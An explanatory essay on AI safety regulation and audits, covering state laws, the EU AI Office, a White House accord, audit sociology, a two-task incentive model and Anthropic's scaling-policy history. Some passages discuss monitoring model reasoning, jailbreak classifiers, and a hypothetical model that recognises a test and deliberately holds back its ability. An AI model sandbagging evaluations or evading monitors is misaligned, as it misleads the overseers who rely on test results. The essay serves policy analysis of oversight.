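# Box-ticking and paper compliance: what it costs to demand verifiable AI safety processes

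## What is a verifiable AI safety process, and who now demands one?

An AI safety process is a company's procedure for finding and limiting the dangers of its AI models, and it is verifiable if someone outside the company can check it. The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of their safety work happens before a model is released, on computers and in meetings that no outsider sees, so anyone who wants to confirm that it took place depends heavily on records: test results, minutes, sign-offs, and a published policy to compare them with. Since September 2025, three American states and the White House have set out demands for this kind of proof, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own. These demands differ considerably in what developers must prove.

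### What there is to check

The published policy is a safety framework, a developer's statement of how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, lists in detail what a large developer's framework must contain. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds (the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk) and what safeguards it applies to a model that reaches one. It must also describe how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The framework must also cover outside assessors, incidents, updates to the framework, and the governance that makes sure staff carry out the rest. The Act defines "catastrophic"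 as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

An outsider can test the model or examine the company. Testing the model means setting it tasks, such as breaking into a secured network, and watching what it does. Examining the company means finding out whether staff ran the tests the company promised in its framework, and whether someone with the power to stop the release read the results. Washington has so far concentrated on models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new models, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by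 the law firm Latham & Watkins. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading developers in early August to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models.

Neither check can replace the other, because a company may release a harmless model after skipping every step in its framework, or a dangerous one after following them all if its tests were poor. Testing a model also requires judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model was capable but unwilling. That was a cautious choice, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a less dangerous model from the same behaviour.

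### Compliance and adequacy

An audit is a structured examination by an independent party against stated criteria, ending in a written conclusion. Depending on the criteria, it can be a compliance review, which checks whether a company did what its framework or the law requires, or an adequacy review, which checks whether those requirements are enough to control the risk.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that before each release two staff members will spend a day asking the new model for help making a nerve agent, and that the head of safety will sign off the result. The staff run the test, the model refuses every request, and the head of safety signs. A compliance reviewer finds the log, the date and the signature, and passes the company. An adequacy reviewer asks what the test could have revealed, and fails the company because someone determined to get the recipe might try for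 months or break the task into innocent-looking questions, and the test covered neither. Conversely, if the staff had replaced the one-day test with a month of much harder testing, the compliance reviewer would have had a deviation to report.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties, which apply to certain developers depending on their size: publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law does not require an outside audit. Earlier proposals would have, according to Steptoe's *California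 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the narrower bill as "very light-touch".

Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to verify their claims. The disclosures therefore cover risk as well as conduct, but the developer chooses the thresholds and tests and grades the results.

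New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins compared it with California's law and found that they differ mostly in detail. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, which the firm distinguishes from a duty to undergo an audit. A developer that said it used third parties rarely, and only for biology, would seem to meet that requirement.

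### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois went further and required frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and no other American state has this requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the audit does not cover it.

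To keep auditors independent, the Illinois General Assembly prohibited any financial interest between the auditor and the company, and any fee that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published, but the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

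The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Act's definitions do not cover that phrase, so the first auditors will have to decide how large a departure is too large. The report must also describe and explain each material deviation and give the rationale for it, which offers some protection to a company that replaced a weak test with a better one. The required recommendations cover only improvements to the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", not to the safeguards themselves. The report must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

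Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions. The same redactions apply when the agency or the Attorney General asks for access to the report, so the state may also have to work from a redacted version. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

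Nearly all of this is compliance review. Under the Act, the framework must cover how the developer itself reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release, and the auditor checks that the developer wrote this down and did it. On a plain reading, the developer with the one-day nerve-agent test would pass the audit.

Two clauses might require more of an auditor. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart whether a head of safety could stop a launch, so a serious assessment of internal controls would have to look at the organisation's decisions. The audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check such a statement, an auditor needs some independent view of the risk, even though the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

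The law firm Cooley reads the duty as more demanding and expects AI audits to involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". The text allows for this but does not clearly require it. Much will depend on who does the audits, and Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

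### The European Union and the White House

European regulators can ask about risk most directly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Because the Office can test the models itself, it need not rely on the companies' documents. Martino Lena, who argues for reform, thinks the Office still works largely with definitions that the companies supply. In practice enforcement runs through a voluntary Code of Practice, and developers that sign it are presumed to comply with the law. The Code requires them to justify choices such as the level of risk they treat as acceptable, but it leaves them latitude over what counts as sufficient justification.

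OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as its makers intend) as the main safeguard. Anyone can read that disclosure, but Martino Lena doubts that better science alone could settle whether the safeguard was adequate.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which has fewer than 400 words and no legal force. Each company promises internal controls over its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating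 as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

"Operating as intended" could mean that a control does what its engineers built it to do. By that reading, a monitor built to catch one hacking attempt in ten is operating as intended if it catches one in ten. It could also mean that the controls achieve the purpose the accord gives them, which includes ensuring that models do not hack other systems. An auditor who judged the controls against that purpose would be examining risk. The signatories have not said which reading they use.

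After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board review by the same day. They will write these standards themselves, and the deadline for doing so is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

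The administration has announced no means of enforcement, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Some of the steps repeat what the companies already did or had already promised, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) observed. The French lawyer Eric Barbry, quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), considered the audit the strongest part of the document but said it would not stop the hacking incidents that prompted the accord.

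### Box-ticking, and the case for checking anyway

Box-ticking is carrying out a required step for the record, with little regard to whether it serves its purpose. Enough of it leads to paper compliance, where a company's documents satisfy the requirement but its practice does not. Demands for verifiable processes may reward this. Safety staff have limited hours, and making a test legible to an auditor leaves them less time to make the test harder. A company that writes its own framework can also make its audit easier by promising less. In early legal advice, Cooley tells developers to build "audit-ready governance structures" and review how they document their testing, and warns that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators. The advice is sensible, and good records help safety work too, but its aim is to get through the audit. The public needs substantive safety, which is an actual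 reduction in the chance or size of harm, whether or not anyone has documented it.

The main argument for verification is that a promise to test a model is easy to publish, and outsiders who cannot check it can only decide whether to believe it. Even an excellent framework protects nobody if staff ignore it, and a compliance review, despite its limits, is the tool that catches this. Verified disclosures would also give better evidence to governments, which Ziosi describes as stuck between entrenching ineffective rules by regulating too early and waiting while the danger grows. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, made an argument about trust. In remarks that the Daily Herald reported, he said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards so that ordinary people could rely on them. The comparison can be tested at least for air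 travel, which has decades of audits and accident records.

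## Why does checking favour what is written down?

Auditors of AI companies depend heavily on records, so staff have a reason to put their effort into work that will show up in them. Researchers described the same incentive in universities, charities, courtrooms and worksites long before anyone proposed auditing AI developers, and two economists modelled it in a few lines of algebra.

### Making an organisation auditable

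The best-known account is *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), in which the British accounting scholar Michael Power traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to a summary of the research by the LSE, Power's university, governments were moving from direct control towards regulators and organisations' own internal checks. Someone then had to verify these checks, which is very hard without a record. Organisations therefore adopted numerical measures of performance to give inspectors something to examine.

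In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) recall this happening in British universities. Schools, universities and charities were all producing "the paper trails, records, and minutes that would make them supposedly auditable", and the work took academics away from teaching, research and looking after students. Their account shows where the time for paperwork came from, but because it is the recollection of two people who disliked the change, it cannot show how much teaching suffered.

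The same steps could happen at an AI company. Suppose that experienced engineers test each new model by trying whatever worries them and arguing about the results over lunch. An auditor has no standard to compare this with, so the company writes a procedure that names the tests, the pass marks and the person who signs. Much of this is an improvement, because the old testing depended on who happened to be there. But the engineers also used to investigate surprises, and the procedure leaves this out because nobody can name surprises in advance. The next auditor uses the procedure as the standard, so an engineer who follows it exactly has done everything the auditor can check.

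Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that keeping an audit trail shapes the dispositions of the people who keep it. If that is right, the engineers might eventually stop thinking of the lunchtime arguments as safety work.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily work, or between its daily work and its goals. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt many procedures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. Having the procedures brings legitimacy and money whether or not they work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and different rules conflict, so staff keep the rules on paper and do the work another way. Meyer and Rowan add that organisations keep their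 goals vague so that nobody can measure failure, and give the example that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients".

They expected this mainly where results are hard to judge, and gave research and development units as one example. AI safety is an extreme case because nobody can count the catastrophes a test prevented.

Meyer and Rowan thought that the good faith of staff often kept decoupled organisations running well, and they did not accuse anyone of fraud. They took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall. They also argued that these organisations keep inspections rare and ceremonial because a searching one would expose the gap between their formal rules and their actual work. Their argument therefore favours audits, provided that inspectors look beyond the paperwork.

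Thirty-five years later, Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to the gap between policy and practice had obscured a more common gap between means and ends. Under pressure to be accountable, organisations increasingly do what their policies say, but this may contribute little to the goal. A developer that skipped its promised nerve-agent test would have the first gap. If it ran the test faithfully but the test was too weak to find anything, it would have the second. Bromley and Powell expected monitoring to cause three problems where the link between means and ends is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never stops, and organisations often divert resources from their core goals.

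Both gaps can exist inside one company. *Lost in Translation*, a case study of four large companies in Greenland, found a gap between working-environment policies and practice at the top, and a gap between means and ends at the local level.

An outsider may also learn very little from the fact that a document exists. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco. Of these charities, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The documents they called strategic plans varied widely. Some charities never put their plans into practice, while others planned routinely but failed to connect the planning to their priorities.

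Power, quoted by Bromley and colleagues, sees a warning sign when an organisation sets up committees and officers "explicitly to manage the external audit process". The audits happen, but the new unit handles them and the rest of the organisation carries on as before. The internal teams that the leading AI companies promised the White House could shield the rest of the company in this way, or they could find faults that nobody else was looking for.

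Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, goes further and argues that stricter compliance can mean less progress towards the goal in fields where cause and effect are hard to trace. Rule-makers in these fields need clear, universal rules and strong incentives to get people to comply at all, but the same rules stop people from adapting to the case in front of them. The argument is theoretical, and its main example is sustainability standards. It implies that when a regulator gets organisations to do what their policies say, those policies may become less effective at achieving their purpose.

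### Symbolic compliance

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman gave reasons to doubt that regulators and courts will notice when a procedure is only for show. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide what a compliant workplace looked like. Employers set up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, which managers and lawyers, and eventually judges, came to treat as signs of compliance. Edelman called the theory legal endogeneity because the organisations that a law regulates end up supplying its meaning.

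*When Organizations Rule*, by Edelman and several co-authors, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over those years, judges grew more willing to infer from the mere presence of anti-discrimination procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most when the plaintiffs had little power and when the legal question depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe. Hetzler's review of Edelman's 2016 book, *Working Law*, quotes Edelman as calling corporate diversity programmes "little more than cosmetic compliance".

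AI auditors in Illinois will face similar questions when they judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" and whether its senior safety staff have real authority. If every large developer has a safety committee with a charter and quarterly minutes, auditors may come to accept those documents as proof of authority, and the developers would then have set their own audit standard without lobbying anyone.

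The court study shows how judges reasoned, but it does not show that the procedures they considered were empty. A grievance procedure can have no effect at one employer and get a harasser dismissed at another. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, accepts much of the theory but argues that this managerial style of compliance is not always harmful.

### Safety work and the safety of work

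*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) draws a distinction that fits AI closely. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, training sessions and reports. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so people rely on evidence of safety work instead.

In a talk to government safety inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) explained that whether someone gets hurt depends on the place, the tools, the people nearby and the way they do the job. A risk assessment can only help if somebody reads it, thinks differently because of it, and then acts differently on site. Workers may pause before a job to think about hazards because it makes them safer, but they write the pause down so that they can show someone later.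 Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller.

Inspectors rely on such documents because the work itself is hard to observe. Even the managers of a road crew may have to phone the supervisor to find out where it is working, and by the time a visitor arrives the crew may be working differently. Checking can also make the records less reliable. Field staff at one company told Provan that they reported only what they could not hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would discover anyway.

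In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety professionals at work. These professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on affirming that safety mattered. Organisational reasons made it difficult for them to change the physical conditions of the work, and they often could not say what a given task was for.

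Rae and Provan do not conclude that companies should throw the paperwork away. Rae told the inspectors that some of it makes a large difference, though it is very hard to tell which parts. A company also needs to convince outsiders that it is doing enough for safety in order to operate.

At an AI developer, safety work includes the framework, the test reports and the committee meetings, while the safety of work corresponds to what the model does and how well its safeguards hold. AI regulators have one advantage over the road inspector, because they can run their own tests on the model.

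### Two kinds of effort

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and it stops tracking what it stood for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a crude case from South Carolina, where in 1989 a geography teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

The harm can occur even when nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that honest teachers would put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity, creative thinking and writing. More generally, paying for one task also draws attention away from the others.

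A simplified version of their model shows how this works for a safety engineer who does two kinds of work. The engineer puts effort e1 into work that an auditor can check and effort e2 into work that leaves nothing to check. Each unit of effort earns a reward of b1 for the first kind and b2 for the second. Since no auditor sees the second kind, b2 has to come from curiosity, conscience or the respect of colleagues. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will teach some higher-order skills without extra pay.

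Effort has a cost to the engineer:

cost = (e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each additional unit of a task more tiring than the last. The number k, which for now lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete: the higher it is, the more effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other. The engineer adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more. For the first task this means b1 = e1 + k·e2, and for the second b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two equations gives:

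e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

The minus sign in the second line means that a higher reward for checkable work reduces the amount of uncheckable work people do, even though the reward for uncheckable work has not changed.

In the table, k = 0.5, b2 = 1, and a new audit requirement raises b1. The last two columns show the total safety the engineer produces, first if both kinds of effort add the same safety per unit, and then if uncheckable effort adds three times as much.

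| Reward for checkable work (b1) | Checkable effort (e1) | Uncheckable effort (e2) | Safety, equal value | Safety, uncheckable worth 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In each successive row, the engineer works harder and produces more documentation, but whether anyone is safer depends on how much the displaced work was worth. Each extra unit of checkable effort displaces k units of uncheckable effort. Here k is 0.5, so the requirement does harm if a unit of uncheckable work is worth more than 1/k = 2 times as much as a unit of checkable work. The threshold falls as k rises. In a team whose total hours are fixed, each extra hour of checkable work displaces a full hour of uncheckable work, so the threshold is 1.

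Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the tasks compete completely and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for measured performance. They used this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and the date is easy to check. A builder with a bonus for speed would neglect the care and helpful advice that the homeowner cannot write into a contract.

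### A filed report and a strange result

Suppose an engineer is reading the logs of a routine hacking test and notices that the model stopped halfway through a task it solved last week. It may be a software glitch, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The company's framework requires a report of the model's success rate by Friday, and investigating the unusual run would take two days.

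An auditor can check whether an engineer wrote a required report, because a missing report leaves a gap in the file. It is harder to check whether the engineer investigated an odd run. An engineer who spends two days on one and finds only a glitch has little to show for the work. If nobody investigates, an auditor is unlikely to find out, because the framework included no commitment to do so and no record is missing.

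The engineer could write up the investigation afterwards, but a compliance reviewer would have no standard to judge it against, because nobody could have specified it beforehand. A company could require staff to log and explain every anomaly. This might help, but a busy team could satisfy the requirement with a long log of trivial anomalies and quick explanations.

It is hard to say whether the two days are worth more than twice as much as the report. Most strange results are probably glitches. But if the model was hiding its ability, the success rate in the report is wrong and would mislead everyone who relied on it. Most of the value of this probing comes from a few cases that nobody can identify in advance, which is also why it is so hard to reward.

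*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes deep outside scrutiny of the leading developers but warns that it could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". It recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, and that they protect the criteria against gaming.

### How far the two kinds of work compete

The argument so far assumes that k is positive, and it often may not be. Written records help people remember. If the next model gives up halfway through the same task, a note about the earlier glitch could save another engineer two days. Records also let a newcomer take over when someone leaves, and they make it harder for a manager who approved a release despite a known problem to deny it later. An engineer may notice the odd run only because they have to write a careful report.

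In such cases k is negative, and the opposite advice follows from the model. With k = −0.5, raising b1 from 1 to 1.5 lifts checkable effort from 2 to 2.67 and uncheckable effort from 2 to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise argued that the case for rewarding test results in schools is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

The value of k probably changes with the amount of paperwork. The first page of notes on a test helps the person who ran it, while the fortieth mostly helps the auditor. A light requirement could therefore improve both kinds of work, while a heavy one crowds out the second. The turning point can't be worked out by general argument, so first-hand accounts from AI companies, such as Anthropic's, are more useful than further theory.

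An audit may also change b2, the reward for uncheckable work. If the prospect of an audit leads executives to take the safety team more seriously, b2 rises along with b1. In the example with k = 0.5, b2 would have to rise from 1 to 1.25 to keep the engineer's probing at its original level. But Provan told the inspectors that people who expect criticism whenever someone checks their work cut back to the bare minimum. If resentment of the audit lowered b2 from 1 to 0.75, the engineer would stop probing.

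A company can also hire separate people to handle the documents. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that rewards for the first do not distort the second. Power considered a very similar arrangement a sign of decoupling. Both could be right. Specialists would free the engineer to investigate strange results, but they might know little about those results when an auditor asked about them. If their salaries come out of the safety budget, documentation will still compete with other safety work, but for money rather than the engineer's time.

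The most serious weakness of the two-task model may be that it leaves out a third task, getting the product released. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that nobody can predict the effect of an incentive without knowing everything else the worker could be doing. At a company racing its competitors, an engineer writing the report might otherwise be helping with the launch. An audit requirement that took hours from the launch would add checkable safety work and might not reduce probing at all.

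## Has this happened inside AI companies?

There is little direct evidence. Most of it concerns one company, Anthropic, and the fullest account comes from Holden Karnofsky, an employee who led the rewriting of its safety framework in February 2026. He described effort going to the wrong priorities and pressure to judge models safe. He also thinks Anthropic would not have built one major safeguard without the framework. He was writing about promises that Anthropic made voluntarily and could revise, so his account is more relevant to rigid commitments than to audits.

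### A test every three months

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, it was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

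Within about a year, one checkable requirement in Anthropic's policy, a round of tests every three months, had displaced better work. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company writes that this schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

At the same time, Anthropic (2026) published a list of the ways it had broken its own rules, and the list is still on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and it thought the delay had made the results better. Some other tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. That lapse is more serious because a weak test can make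 a dangerous model look harmless, although Anthropic judged the risk to be low. It found both lapses by comparing its conduct with its policy, so a compliance review can find important breaches as well as trivial ones, but someone still has to judge which are important.

### Karnofsky's complaints

Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a looser policy the next month.

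Karnofsky warned that the people who care most about safety often do much of the work a framework creates, and that compliance can divert them from what should be their top priorities. He also warned that staff who think a safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and not its spirit, an instance of Goodhart's law. These claims come closest to describing box-ticking but have the least evidence behind them. He presented both as risks of policies that demand a lot of work for a modest benefit, and gave no count of hours lost and no example of a safeguard that staff had met in letter only.

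On security, Karnofsky said the policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its network, so that a thief would struggle to copy such large files. He thought these limits were a reasonable bet and welcomed the growth in security staff and skills that came with them. But he worried that Anthropic had underinvested in many small, dull improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

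Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed that it required protection against theft by a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may be right, but the amendment also shows how easily a developer can change the standard that a compliance reviewer would apply.

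His most serious complaint concerned risk assessments. Staff generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached the next levels of ability. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready without pausing or slowing down drastically. A finding that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

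Pressure of this kind can most easily sway a decision when the evidence is ambiguous, and by then it was. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although a finding below the threshold did not require one. This supports Karnofsky's description of the conditions, but it does not show that pressure changed an assessment.

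Karnofsky has a stake as a senior employee of the company, and he had reason to emphasise the harm done by the old policy because it was his main justification for the new one. But he also said that the company was under pressure to find its own models safe, which does not flatter the company, and he took responsibility for some of the design he was criticising.

### The jailbreak defences

Karnofsky also credited the old policy with a specific achievement. It put pressure on Anthropic to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, for example by disguising a request for help with a chemical weapon. Largely because of that pressure, researchers gave priority to developing the company's main defence against jailbreaks, a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers.

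Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as those products changed. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests, so other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who should get an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. All these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, and a failure by any of them could have undone the others' work.

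The policy set a public goal that the company's leaders supported. It also gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to meet regularly with many departments and to get involved in decisions that might weaken the defences. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without the policy. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, since the classifiers cover only a narrow set of dangers.

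Even the paperwork helped. Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed its protections met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of where it was weakest. When someone later proposed changing how the classifiers worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. In the two-task model, this is the case where k is negative, meaning that record-keeping makes other safety work easier.

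Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His remedy was to make fewer binding promises and publish more about risk, so his view gives little support to arguments against disclosure.

### Version 3.0 and the dispute over it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

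Critics focused on Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others because they had never expected the company to pause, and because the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not adopt similar protections. On balance they came to favour the new policy, because they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep.

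They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it is "grading its own homework". Some of the early goals were also easy to meet. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met one by launching a set of research projects and another by writing an internal report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a harder, later goal, which was to build a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic marked this goal complete in October 2026. The test was based on results and used outsiders' findings, although Anthropic did the comparison itself.

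The policy also provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, a review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also assess whether the reasoning in a Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic must commission this second review only when a report covers models above a very high threshold of ability and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps to oversee the company asks for it.

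In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum, and the reviewers have disagreed with it. In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### Did lighter consequences make Anthropic more candid?

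Karnofsky predicted that being honest in Risk Reports would be easier once an unwelcome finding no longer triggered drastic duties. That prediction has since been partly tested. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress now commits the company to a list of security and monitoring work but not to a pause. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

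This fits the prediction, but there are other explanations. AI had advanced a great deal since February. Anthropic also made the announcement in a prospectus for investors, where a misleading statement can bring lawsuits. Five days earlier, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic was slow to admit it even under the gentler policy. Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold twice since February.

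Readers can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company had withdrawn a promise to pause nine months earlier, and the new pause fulfilled only part of it, because the promise had covered development as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive published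 that month, still called pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and also proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. The episode is roughly the reverse of paper compliance. It suggests that outsiders should be cautious about inferring a company's conduct from its framework, whether the framework contains a commitment or lacks one.

### A second framework for the law

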